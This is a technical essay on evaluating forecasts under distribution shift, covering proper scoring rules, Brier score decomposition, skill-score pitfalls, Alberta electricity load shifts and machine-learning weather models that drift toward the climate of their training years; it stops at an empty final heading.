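# Evaluating predictive models when the world shifts: lessons from energy and weather forecasting

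## Forecast scores, calibration and kinds of shift

Forecast verification is the systematic comparison of forecasts with what happened. Weather services and electricity companies can do this more regularly than most because they issue forecasts every day and learn within hours or days how large the errors were. A weather service forecasts temperature, wind and the chance of rain. A grid operator forecasts load, the electricity demand measured on its network, and the output of wind and solar farms.

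The models behind energy and weather forecasts are built on past data, but the climate is warming, rooftop solar is spreading, and people are changing when and how they use electricity. The resulting difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives is called distribution shift. Machine-learning models face it in every field, though rarely with such a long record of dated forecasts and outcomes to study. Average error alone is not enough to explain why forecasts in that record get worse, because the model may be out of date, the weather may have become harder to forecast, or the meter may no longer measure what it used to.

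### Calibration and sharpness

A probability forecast gives an event a probability between 0 and 1, such as 0.3 for rain tomorrow. For a quantity such as temperature, the forecast is a probability distribution. Weather services usually derive this distribution from an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time that together represent the uncertainty. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, since neither rain nor a dry day is surprising after a 30% forecast. Forecasters therefore verify many forecasts together, as the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization body, explains in its guide to forecast verification.

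Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 60 days and a 60% chance on 40 others, and it rains on 6 of the 60 days and 20 of the 40. The 10% forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches the observed frequency, but the 60% forecasts are too high because rain followed only half of them. A reliability diagram plots forecast probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of similar forecasts. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and forecasts that are too high lie below it. In this example, the point for the 10% forecasts is on the diagonal, and the point for the 60% forecasts is below it, at 0.6 across and 0.5 up. A flat line of points would mean that it rained about equally often whatever the forecast was. A point based on only five forecasts mostly reflects chance, so the diagram should be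 read alongside the number of forecasts in each group.

For forecasts of a whole distribution, Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, recommend a histogram of the probability integral transform, which shows where each outcome fell within its own forecast distribution. If the forecast put 80% of its probability below the temperature that then occurred, the value for that day is 0.8. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes over many days should fall in each tenth of the distribution, making the histogram flat. A U shape means that outcomes fall in the tails too often because the distributions are too narrow, while a hump in the middle means the distributions are too wide. A load forecaster who missed a year of growth in demand would find too many outcomes at the right-hand end.

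A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that climatology, here the long-run frequency of the event, is always a calibrated forecast. In the example it rained on 26 days in 100, so a forecaster who gave 26% every day would have had perfect calibration but would not have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Such a forecast lacks sharpness, which is the narrowness or decisiveness of the issued distributions. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method sharp if its prediction intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast such as climatology. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, combine the two properties in the rule that forecasters should maximise sharpness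 subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can produce sharp forecasts by being overconfident.

Bröcker's argument concerns forecasts issued over a long period under more or less stationary conditions, and the paper expressly leaves aside time-dependent problems. Once the frequency of rain changes, the old climatology is no longer a calibrated forecast.

### Scores

Calibration and sharpness are separate properties, and a comparison of two forecasters usually needs one number. A scoring rule supplies it by assigning a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, so that lower is better. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is smallest when the forecaster states the true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier, writing in 1950, with first seeking a rule that a dishonest forecaster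 could not "play". For an event with outcome y = 1 if it happens and y = 0 if it does not, Brier's score for a forecast probability p is

BS = (p − y)²

averaged over all the forecasts. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. To see why honesty pays, suppose the true probability is q. The expected score of a forecast p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

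and the only part under the forecaster's control, (p − q)², vanishes when p equals q. The plain distance between p and y has no such property. With a true probability of 0.3, its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0, so a forecaster marked that way does best by denying any chance of rain.

The pinball score does the same job for quantiles. A quantile forecast at level τ is a value that the outcome should stay below with probability τ; a grid operator might want the load that demand will stay below nine times in ten. For a forecast z and an outcome y the score is

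τ(y − z) if y is at or above z, and (1 − τ)(z − y) if y is below it.

If the 90% quantile forecast is 10,000 megawatts (MW), a load of 10,500 MW incurs a penalty of 0.9 × 500 = 450, while a load of 9,500 MW incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 500 = 50. The penalties are deliberately unequal. Raising the forecast by one megawatt reduces the penalty by 0.9 whenever the load is above the forecast and increases it by 0.1 whenever the load is below. These changes balance exactly when the load is below the forecast nine times as often as above it.

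For the full distribution of a number, meteorologists mostly use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write F(x) for the probability that the forecast gives to outcomes at or below x. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 once x has reached the observed value and 0 before that. In effect this is a Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", added up over every possible threshold x. It also equals twice the average of the pinball score over all quantile levels. Waghmare and Ziegel give an equivalent form that is easier to compute by hand: the mean distance between the forecast values and the outcome, minus half the mean distance between two values drawn independently from the forecast. Suppose an ensemble has two members, 20 and 24 degrees, and the day reaches 25. The mean distance to the outcome is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Two independent draws differ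 by 4 degrees half the time and by nothing otherwise, 2 on average, so the deduction is 1 and the CRPS is 2 degrees. A single forecast of 22 would have scored 3, because for a point forecast the CRPS is just the absolute error.

The choice among proper scores matters. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that all proper scores rank the true distribution best but can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. All real forecasters are imperfect, and the rankings differ most over extremes.

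A raw score also means little without something to hold it against. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it becomes to get a good Brier score with no skill at all: for an event that happens on 1% of days, a flat forecast of zero scores 0.01. Hence the skill score,

skill = 1 − S/S_ref

where S is the score of the forecast and S_ref the score of a reference forecast on the same cases. The usual references are climatology and persistence, which repeats the latest comparable observation. A forecast that scores 0.12 where climatology scores 0.16 has a skill of 0.25. Zero means no improvement on the reference, 1 is perfection, and there is no lower limit.

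Wheatcroft (2019) argues in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that skill scores, which are widely used in weather forecasting, do more harm than good. One reason is that a perfect score is often impossible. Errors in measurements of the atmosphere grow, so even a flawless model could issue only a distribution, and a skill of 0.4 may be close to the best achievable score or far below it. Skill scores are also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft shows that if two forecasting systems have errors from the same normal distribution, so that neither is better, the expected skill of one against the other on mean squared error is 1 − N/(N − 2) for N forecasts. This is −0.02 for a hundred forecasts but −0.25 for ten. The plain difference between the two mean squared errors has no such bias. A storm or a price spike may last ten days, so the bias is worst in the episodes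 that people most want to study.

### What moves a Brier score

In 1973 Allan Murphy, a pioneer of verification, showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Suppose the forecaster gives the probability pₖ on nₖ of N occasions, and the event follows with frequency oₖ on those occasions and with frequency ō overall. Then

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

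resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so a small value is good despite its name. Resolution measures how far the forecasts sort the days into groups with different frequencies of rain. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, and *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes it as the variance outside the forecaster's control. It equals the Brier score of climatology and peaks when the event happens half the time. Authors use different terms for these quantities. Waghmare and Ziegel write of miscalibration and discrimination, and *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses "sharpness" for uncertainty minus resolution, which differs from the narrowness of the issued distributions.

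For the 100 days above, uncertainty is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. Resolution is 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.26)² + 0.4 × (0.50 − 0.26)² = 0.0384. Only the 60% forecasts were off, so the reliability term is 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.50)² = 0.004. The score is 0.1924 − 0.0384 + 0.004 = 0.158, and the skill against climatology is 0.18. The forecaster's overconfidence raised the score by much less than resolution lowered it. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) defines a useful forecast as one whose resolution exceeds its reliability term, and this forecast meets that definition.

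A forecaster might give a 10% chance every day to an event whose base rate, the frequency with which it occurs, is 10%. This forecast is calibrated, has no resolution, and scores 0.09. The base rate then changes, but the forecast stays at 10%.

| Base rate | Uncertainty | Reliability term | Brier score of a constant 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
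| 20% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

When the event becomes twice as common, the score worsens from 0.09 to 0.17. Of that increase, 0.07 comes from outcomes that are harder to forecast, and even a forecaster who knew the new base rate would have seen it. Miscalibration accounts for the remaining 0.01. A worse score therefore does not by itself show a worse model. The top row of the table is more misleading, because the score improves when the event becomes rarer even though the forecast is no longer calibrated.

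The 0.01 matters even though it is small. An operator who keeps reserves for an event with a 10% chance, when the chance is 20%, is wrong by a factor of two. The skill score may not reveal this error either if its reference climatology is out of date. The forecast has a skill of 1 − 0.17/0.16, or about −0.06, against the new climatology, but zero against an old climatology of 10%, because the two forecasts are identical.

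The Joint Working Group also warns that pooling data can make a forecaster look skilful when they are not. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one season and 50% in another, and a forecaster always quotes the season's frequency. The forecaster has zero skill within each season. When the two seasons are pooled, the mean score is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, while the pooled base rate of 30% has an uncertainty of 0.21, so the skill appears to be 0.19. Merging the years before and after a shift into one sample can produce the same illusion.

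The decomposition needs more data than is available soon after a shift. After 30 independent days at a true rate of 20%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to confidently rule out the old rate of 10%. After 100 days, the standard error falls to 4 points. Real data would require more days because consecutive days tend to be similar. Comparing two forecasters on the same cases is safer than following one forecaster across a change, because both face the same harder outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite work that justifies such comparisons even when conditions are not stationary.

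### Kinds of shift

A load model takes inputs x, such as temperature, hour and day of the week, and forecasts the load y. The joint distribution of x and y is P(x) × P(y | x), and either factor can change. P(x) describes how often each set of inputs occurs, and P(y | x) describes how load is distributed given those inputs.

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common but their relation to load stays the same, as in a summer with more hot days. Suppose a model errs by 2% on mild days and 5% on hot ones. If hot days go from 5 to 20 in a 90-day summer, its average error rises from 2.2% to 2.7%, even though its error on each kind of day is unchanged. The problem is worse when the new inputs lie outside the old range. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung, 2025), a study of hourly load in Alberta, Canada, contrasts linear regression,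 which can extrapolate, with decision trees, which average past loads and so cannot forecast a load higher than any in their training data.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. As households install air conditioners, for example, an afternoon at 32 degrees brings more load than it did five years earlier. A model trained on the earlier years will be about right on mild days and too low on hot ones. Alberta provides a winter example. According to the Alberta Electric System Operator's (AESO) *2025 Annual Market Statistics* (2026), load reached a record 12,785 MW in December 2025, 3.2% above the previous record of January 2024, even though the weather was more than 10 degrees warmer. One peak hour is weak evidence, but AESO also finds that most of the year's load growth remains after adjustment for temperature.

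Whether a change is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on which variables the modeller measures. If more households install air conditioners, electricity demand rises on hot days. This is a concept shift for a model that predicts demand from temperature alone, but a covariate shift for one that also includes the number of air conditioners as an input.

A change of base rate is a change in how often an event occurs, such as daily load passing a threshold. In AESO's list of peak loads for each summer and winter half-year, one of the five peaks from summer 2021 to summer 2023 exceeded 12,000 MW, and all of the next five did. More extreme weather can cause such a change, as can higher demand in the same weather, so the count of exceedances is not enough to identify the cause. Comparing forecast errors at the same temperatures before and after the change is more informative. Stable errors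 suggest covariate shift, while a new bias at the same temperature suggests concept shift.

It may also be a sign that the target no longer measures the same thing. Many Alberta factories and oil sands sites generate some of their own electricity, which isn't counted in the load on the public grid. In 2023 grid load in the province's South planning region fell by 6.5%. Ahmadi and colleagues, citing the grid operator AESO's report for that year, put the real loss of demand at about 0.5%, because new on-site generation met the rest. AESO reports that in 2025 metered grid load in the South rose by 7.5% (62 MW) while self-supplied load fell by 13.7% (36 MW), so actual demand grew by only 2.4%. AESO says self-supply likely fell across the province because lower market prices made grid power cheaper than running an on-site plant. A forecaster who saw only grid load would have overestimated both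 the fall in demand in 2023 and the rise in 2025.

The same gap appears in province-wide totals. Between 2018 and 2023, average system load, which counts electricity carried over the grid plus losses, fell by 3.2%. Alberta Internal Load, which also includes self-supplied electricity, rose by 1.1%. Alberta Internal Load is still incomplete because AESO has no data on the output of small generators such as rooftop solar panels. The capacity of these generators has grown by nearly 200 MW since the end of 2023, and AESO believes that their output masks some of the demand from a growing population.

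When a factory starts generating power with its own turbine, it draws less from the grid, and a forecast of grid load may come out too high. Whether the model is wrong depends on what the forecast is for. The operator who balances the grid needs to predict metered load, so for that purpose the model is wrong, and the cause is an ordinary concept shift. For a planner who wants to know how much electricity people use, the model may still be accurate, because the meter no longer records all of that use. The statistics look the same in both cases, and only someone who knows what the meter covers can tell them apart.

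Shifts also differ in their timing. Ahmadi and colleagues class the drop in Alberta's load in May 2020, during the pandemic, as sudden, along with the wildfires of May 2023, which cut load by 5.2% in the Northwest region and 4.0% in the Central region. The spread of rooftop solar around Calgary is gradual. In 2023 it offset population growth and left regional load 0.3% lower, a change too small to detect from any single day. Extreme cold that produces new winter peaks is recurring. Old data is misleading after a sudden and lasting change, and it slowly loses value under gradual change. It remains valuable when changes recur, and a modeller who keeps only the last twelve months may discard the only comparable cold spell. No fixed training window suits all three kinds of shift, and on the first day of a sudden drop nobody knows whether it will last.

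### Testing forward in time

A test meant to reveal shift has to use the model as a forecaster would. The evaluator fits the model to data up to some date, forecasts the next day or month, and scores the result. The evaluator then moves the date forward, refits the model if a working forecaster would have done so, and repeats the process to the end of the record. The training data can grow at each step or cover a sliding window of, say, the last two years. Both approaches produce a series of scores over time, which shows when a shift affected the forecasts and how long they took to recover.

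The common alternative in machine learning is to hold out a random share of the data. For hourly load, this is close to useless as a test of forecasting. If a random fifth of the hours goes into the test set, about 64% of the test hours have both neighbouring hours in the training set, so the model only has to fill the gap between them. A more serious problem is that a random split removes distribution shift, which is the difference between training data and later data. In Alberta's record, it puts four fifths of the lockdown hours into training and one fifth into testing, the same proportions as for every other period.

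Ahmadi and colleagues divided their data by time, using 2011 to 2021 for training, 2022 for choosing settings, and 2023 for the test, after refitting on all the earlier years. They forecast one hour ahead with a separate model for each of 42 areas. Ridge regression, a linear method, had a mean error of 2.14% of an area's peak load, against 2.35% for two methods built on decision trees. This design is far better than a random split, but it tests the methods on only one year, which included wildfires. Only a rolling test could show whether ridge regression would also have led in 2020. Ridge regression had a mean error of 0.82% in New England, where the researchers found no drift between training and test data and the zones behave much alike. The difference between the two ridge regression errors reflects the power systems at least as much as the method.

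Rolling forward also requires every input to be available when the forecast is issued. The Alberta models include a marker for the pandemic period, from May 2020 to December 2022. This is harmless in a test on 2023, but a rolling test through the spring of 2020 would have to omit the marker because nobody knew those dates yet. The models also use weather and market values for the hour being forecast, on the assumption that hour-ahead forecasts supply them. That assumption is mild one hour ahead, but at a lead time of ten days (the interval between issuing a forecast and the time it is for), using recorded weather instead of forecast weather would make almost any load model look good. A model pretrained on a large collection of time series may also have been trained on data from the test period.

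## Weather forecasts in a warming climate

As the climate warms, a climatology built from past decades understates how often hot days occur, so using it as the reference forecast makes other forecasts look better than they are. Forecasts also get worse if the model was trained on data from a cooler climate. These two effects can partly cancel in a skill score.

### Two islands

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, use an imaginary planet to explain the problem with the reference. The planet is all ocean except for two small islands. Its weather is unpredictable, so a forecaster can do no better than give each island's long-run distribution. Daily maximum temperature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 on both islands, with mean α on the first and −α on the second. The event to forecast is a maximum temperature above zero. For each value of α, they simulated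 40,000 days. They drew each day's 100-member ensemble from the island's own distribution, independently of the outcome, and then scored both islands together.

When α is zero the skill is zero, as it should be. As α grows, the Brier skill score rises, although the forecasters on both islands still have no real forecasting ability. It rises because the pooled reference stays at 50% whatever α is, so its Brier score is always 0.25. With α = 1, the event has a probability of 0.84 on one island and 0.16 on the other, and a forecaster who quotes these numbers has an expected Brier score of 0.1335 on both. The skill is then 1 − 0.1335/0.25, or 0.47. With α = 2 it is 0.91, and good and mediocre forecasters both look nearly perfect, so the score is also of little use for comparing them.

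The effect is large in real data too. Hamill and Juras computed the equitable threat score for 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over the contiguous United States. This score rates yes-or-no forecasts, and random guesses get a zero. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all grid points. It fell to about 0.28 when they sorted the grid points into six classes by how often it rains that much, scored each class and averaged the results.

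### From places to decades

Pooling decades inflates skill in the same way as pooling islands, or the two seasons in the earlier rain example. Suppose the probability of a hot day is 0.1 in an early period and 0.3 in a late period of the same length. A forecaster who always forecasts the current period's base rate has a mean Brier score of 0.15, while always forecasting the pooled rate of 0.2 gives 0.16. The forecaster's skill relative to the pooled rate is therefore 0.0625, even though the forecast is the same for every day within a period.

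The illusion of skill grows if the reference is outdated. In the late period, a climatology that still gives 10% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. The constant 30% forecast scores 0.21, so its skill is 0.16 against that climatology but zero against a reference of 30%.

Pooling also lets places where an event is common dominate the total score, an effect that is easier to miss. In another experiment, Hamill and Juras made one island unpredictable and used forecasts for the other that had a 0.9 correlation with the outcome. They then widened the spread of temperatures on the predictable island, which raised the event's frequency there from 3% of days to 26%. The combined threat score rose from 0.19 to 0.50, although the correlation had not changed. Warming makes hot days more common, so recent years get more weight in a pooled score. If a forecaster in the example above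 had a skill of 0 in the early period and 0.4 in the late one, the plain average would be 0.2. Adding up the scores of both periods, even with the right reference for each, gives 0.28.

Hamill and Juras recommend computing a separate skill score for each group of cases with a similar base rate, and averaging the scores if a single number is necessary. Splitting the cases this way leaves small samples, in which skill scores are noisy and, as Wheatcroft showed, biased. Estimating the base rate from the same days being tested also makes the forecaster look worse than they are, because the reference forecast then fits those days too well.

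Another remedy is to change the definition of the event. If "hot" means above the 90th percentile for the place and period, a tenth of days are hot in every place and period, and pooling does no harm. But as Hamill and Juras admit, this may no longer answer the user's question. The load on a power network depends on the actual temperature, and a day at 35 °C strains it even if such days have become common. Finally, they advise scoring a set of climatological forecasts first to check that the skill comes out at zero, which takes very little work.

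### The years behind a normal

The climate changes gradually, so weather services have to choose which past years represent the present. They average those years to get a climate normal, which they treat as usual for a place and season. By convention a normal covers 30 years and is replaced once a decade; the current standard period is 1991–2020. Forecasters do not always follow this schedule. The International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University began its seasonal forecasts in 1997 with normals for 1961–1990. It moved to 1969–1998 in July 2001, an unusual period that it chose because updated global data were late, and to 1971–2000 in January 2003. Barnston, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, measured how far these normals lagged behind the climate. The median temperature of 1998–2008 reached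 at least the 95th percentile of 1971–2000 at 15% of land grid points, and at least the 95th percentile of 1961–1990 at 30%.

A utility that plans for demand in a "normal" year faces the same choice. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration also publishes 15-year normals, for 2006–2020, for users who want a more recent baseline. An average over fewer years lags the warming less but is noisier. For example, suppose a season's mean temperature varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the expected value rises by 0.03 degrees a year. An average of the last n years then falls short of next year's expected value by 0.03 × (n + 1)/2 degrees, and its random error is 1/√n degrees. The table combines the two into a typical (root-mean-square) error, in degrees.

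| Estimate of next year's normal | Warming of 0.03 degrees a year | No warming |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the last 30 years | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Mean of the last 15 years | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Mean of the last 10 years | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Straight line through the last 30 years | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The 30-year mean is the best choice when the climate is stable but the worst when it is warming. A normal that stays fixed for a decade does even worse, because by 2026 the middle of 1991–2020 is about 20 years in the past, and at this rate the climate warms 0.6 degrees in that time. Barnston and colleagues list similar alternatives to the fixed 30-year normal: the mean of the last ten years, updated annually; a linear trend, which they consider riskier; and an average of climate-model projections centred on the current year. They point out that all of these contain a prediction. A forecaster who uses one is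 therefore measuring skill against another forecast, which can also be wrong.

### When the trend supplies the skill

IRI's seasonal forecasts show how an outdated normal affects real forecasts. They give the probabilities that temperatures over a three-month season will be below, near or above normal, where each category covers a third of the seasons in the base period. From 1997 to 2008, temperatures in the tropics were above normal in 68% of cases and below normal in 10%, but the average forecast probabilities were 43% and 23%. The forecasters moved their probabilities away from one third in the right direction, but by less than half as much as they should have, partly because their climate models still used fixed, outdated greenhouse gas concentrations.

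Barnston and colleagues scored the forecasts with two measures, only one of which rewards this lean. The ranked probability skill score extends the Brier skill score to ordered categories. The reference forecast here gives each of the three categories a one-third chance, so a correct lean towards warmth raises the score. The generalised relative operating characteristic score takes pairs of seasons with different outcomes and measures how often the forecasts ranked them correctly. Chance gives 0.5, and leaning towards warmth equally in every season doesn't change the score. Temperature forecasts made half a month ahead scored 0.174 on the first measure and 0.619 on the second in the tropics, and 0.064 and 0.522 outside them. Outside the tropics, the forecasts therefore did better than the old normal but barely distinguished warm seasons from cool ones.

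Comparing the tropical forecasts with a constant probability gives an estimate of how much of their skill required any forecasting. For the above-normal category alone, the issued forecasts had a Brier skill score of 0.20. Quoting their average probability of 43% every time would have scored about 0.17. Quoting 68% every time would have scored 0.35, although nobody could have known that number in 1997. In Murphy's decomposition, the issued forecasts had a reliability term of 0.0605 and a resolution term of only 0.0097.

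Trend skill can still be useful. On the two islands it was an artefact because every inhabitant already knew the local climate, but people in a warming climate may not know theirs. A power company in the tropics that planned by the 1971–2000 normal would have expected one season in three to be above normal, when in fact two in three were. IRI's forecast of 43% would have moved the company's plans in the right direction, so skill against the old normal is the right measure of how useful the forecast was to such a company.

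The company could have gained more by updating its normal, but a single skill score does not show this. It is therefore reasonable to report skill against both the old normal and an updated one. The first score measures what a user gains by abandoning the old normal, and the second measures what the forecaster adds beyond the update. The constant 30% forecast of hot days scores 0.16 against the old normal and 0 against the updated one.

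The choice of measure can change which forecast scores better. IRI's staff adjusted the output of their climate models by hand before issuing it, mostly by toning down confident forecasts. In the tropics, the unadjusted output had the better ranked probability skill score, 0.188 against 0.174, because it put more probability on warmth. On the measure that ignores the trend, the issued forecasts scored slightly higher, 0.619 against 0.610.

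### Forecasts that resemble earlier winters

A machine-learning weather model has something like an unintended climate normal, set by the years it was trained on. Most such models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather) that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by fitting a physical model to observations. A typical model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, computes the state six hours later, and repeats the step on its own output until it reaches the day it is forecasting. If the training data run from 1979 to 2017, their midpoint is 1998, but the forecast starts from today's atmosphere, which includes the warming so far. Evaluators need to test whether the forecast then drifts back towards the climate of the training years.

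Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined two such models, NVIDIA's FourCastNet v2 (the small version) and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. They compared daily forecasts with ERA5 for five northern winters, from December 2020 to February 2025, over all land except Antarctica and Greenland. The errors below are in kelvins, and a minus sign means the forecast was too cold.

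| | FourCastNet v2 | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 1979–2015 | 1979–2017 |
| Mean error, 2 days ahead | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| Mean error, 9 days ahead | −0.45 | −0.07 |
| Hottest 10% of forecasts, 9 days ahead | −0.91 | −0.34 |
| Coldest 10% of forecasts, 9 days ahead | about 0 | +0.12 |

Landsberg and Barnes then looked for the five-year span of past winters that each set of forecasts most resembled. The span was 15 to 20 years earlier than the winters being forecast, and 20 to 25 years earlier for the eastern United States. They attribute the cold error to a pull towards the mean of the training data. The error is concentrated in the hottest forecasts, which fits that explanation, because days as cold as a cold day in 2020–2025 are two to three times as common in the training data as days as hot as a hot day in that period.

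The cold errors are clear, but the periods that the forecasts appear to match are less certain, because ERA5 has no winters later than those tested. Where a forecast was too warm, it could not match a later period, which biases the matches towards the past. The pattern in the tails could also come from how the models are trained. Models that learn by minimising squared error tend to damp extremes at long lead times, which makes hot days too cool and cold days too warm by similar amounts. Damping of 0.45 K in each tail, combined with FourCastNet's mean error of −0.45 K, would give errors of −0.90 K for the hottest forecasts and zero for the coldest, almost exactly what Landsberg and Barnes found. This would not explain the mean error, but it would explain the tails without a special shortage of hot days.

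Their third model is better evidence that old training data biases predictions toward a past climate. ACE2, from the research institute Ai2, is a climate model that runs freely for decades and receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. Its developers trained it on data from 1940 to 2022 but held back some years, including 1996–2010. Because the training data included years after 2010, the model's output could have resembled a later climate. Instead, in the held-back winters ACE2 was 0.35 K too cold on average and again resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. The errors were largest in the regions, season and part of the temperature range that had warmed most. For ACE2 that part was the cold end of the range, the opposite end from the weather models. Supplying the carbon dioxide concentration was evidently not enough to remove the bias.

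### Forecasts started in 1955 and 2049

A few recent winters are not enough to separate the effect of warming from a fault that a model would have in any climate. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*, addressed this by testing the same models in three climates. They ran Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and version 0.2.1 of ECMWF's AIFS, starting a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The year 1955, about 1.4 K colder than 2023, stood in for the pre-industrial climate. The data for 2049, about 1.5 K warmer than 2023, came from a detailed climate simulation. The table gives the approximate drift in global mean temperature over ten days, in kelvins.

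| Year of the starting conditions | AIFS | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2023 | about 0 | about 0 | −0.3 |
| 2049 | −0.4 | about 0 | −0.7 |

AIFS forecasts warm from a cold start and cool from a warm one, as they would if the model were pulled towards its training climate. Within ten days, forecasts started in 2049 lose more than a quarter of the temperature difference between 2049 and 2023. Pangu-Weather cools from every start, so at least part of its cold error is unrelated to warming. This weakens the case that warming explains that model's cold error in recent winters. GraphCast appears unaffected in 2049 only because cooling over land cancels strong warming over the tropical oceans.

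Even so, the main conclusion of Rackow and colleagues is that the models are robust. The models' root-mean-square errors for 2049 were comparable to those for 2023, and those for 1955 were only somewhat worse. A model can drift and still score well because a small bias has little effect on root-mean-square error. If a forecast has random errors of 2.5 K, a bias of 0.4 K raises its root-mean-square error only to 2.53 K. Such a bias is negligible to someone who wants tomorrow's temperature, but it matters to someone who adds up a season of forecasts to estimate heating demand, because the random errors average out and the bias remains.

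The 2049 forecasts start from a simulation and are checked against the same simulation. It was produced with a version of ECMWF's physical model. AIFS and GraphCast were trained partly on output from ECMWF's physical model, and Rackow and colleagues suspect that this made both look more accurate than they are. They also ran the models on the simulation's data for 2020 and 2025 and found the strong cold bias only in 2049, so mixing data sources is unlikely to have caused it.

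Some of the drift occurs because none of the three models has sea ice among its inputs. In the simulation, the Weddell Sea off Antarctica has lost much of its sea ice by 2049, and all three models cool the area sharply in their forecasts. The same atmospheric state now occurs over a different surface, which is a concept shift for a model without sea ice as an input. Adding that input, as Rackow and colleagues propose, would turn much of the concept shift into a covariate shift.

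### Training without strong cyclones

Average temperature is a mild test of a forecasting model. A greater worry is an event stronger than anything in the training data, which climate researchers call a gray swan if it is physically possible. Waiting for such an event would provide only one test case, so in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data and retrained the model from scratch.

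Sun and colleagues trained five versions of the original FourCastNet on ERA5 data for 1979–2015. The first version used all the data. For the second, they removed every global weather state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the threshold for a Category 3 to 5 cyclone. This removed a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed a quarter at random but kept all the strong storms. For the last two, they removed strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times, which produced 25 models, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018–2023 with a central pressure below 970 hPa, which they treat as Category 5 within ERA5.

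The full and control versions forecast the deepening of these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weakly. Forecasts from the version without strong storms followed the real storm for about a day, then deepened more slowly as the pressure approached 988 hPa and barely got below 980. If a storm was already stronger than that at the start of the forecast, the model weakened it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from each of the full and control versions passed the Category 5 mark, while every forecast from the version without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa. A forecaster relying on that version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and would have seen no sign of a problem in the output.

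The control version rules out the smaller training set as the cause. The data still included low pressures, because winter storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa. Those storms did not help because they form by a different mechanism and their winds relate differently to their pressure. Storms from another ocean were useful, since the versions that lacked one basin's strong storms still forecast many Category 5 storms there. The version without Pacific storms about matched the full version in 3 of 13 western Pacific cases. All versions had similar error scores for global and for tropical weather, so the usual summary figures did not reveal the failure.

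The design is the cleanest of the three, but it tests a larger jump than warming is likely to produce. Removing Categories 3 to 5 from the training data leaves a wide gap between the strongest training storms and the test storms, whereas a record storm in a warmer ocean might be only slightly stronger than any in the training data. The experiment also covers only one early model. Sun and colleagues expect the result to hold for other models that learn in the same way, but say this is speculation.

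In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) from the same group later tested newer models on a real storm. In April 2024, the storm brought about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, averaged over a square 100 km on each side. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, while a third model, FuXi, got the timing right but produced only about 25 mm. The group proposes "translocation" as the explanation, meaning that the models had learned from equally strong storms of the same type in other regions. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rain from all such storms outside Dubai at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai then dropped to slightly above 30 mm, while its global scores hardly changed.

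This is weaker evidence for translocation than the cyclone experiment. Capping the rain left the strong storms in the training data but paired them with false rainfall totals, which taught GraphCast that such storms bring 30 mm. Even a model able to extrapolate from weaker storms might have failed in the same way. Still, both studies suggest that a model can predict a local record if its training data include similar events from other parts of the world.

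### Newer models and retraining

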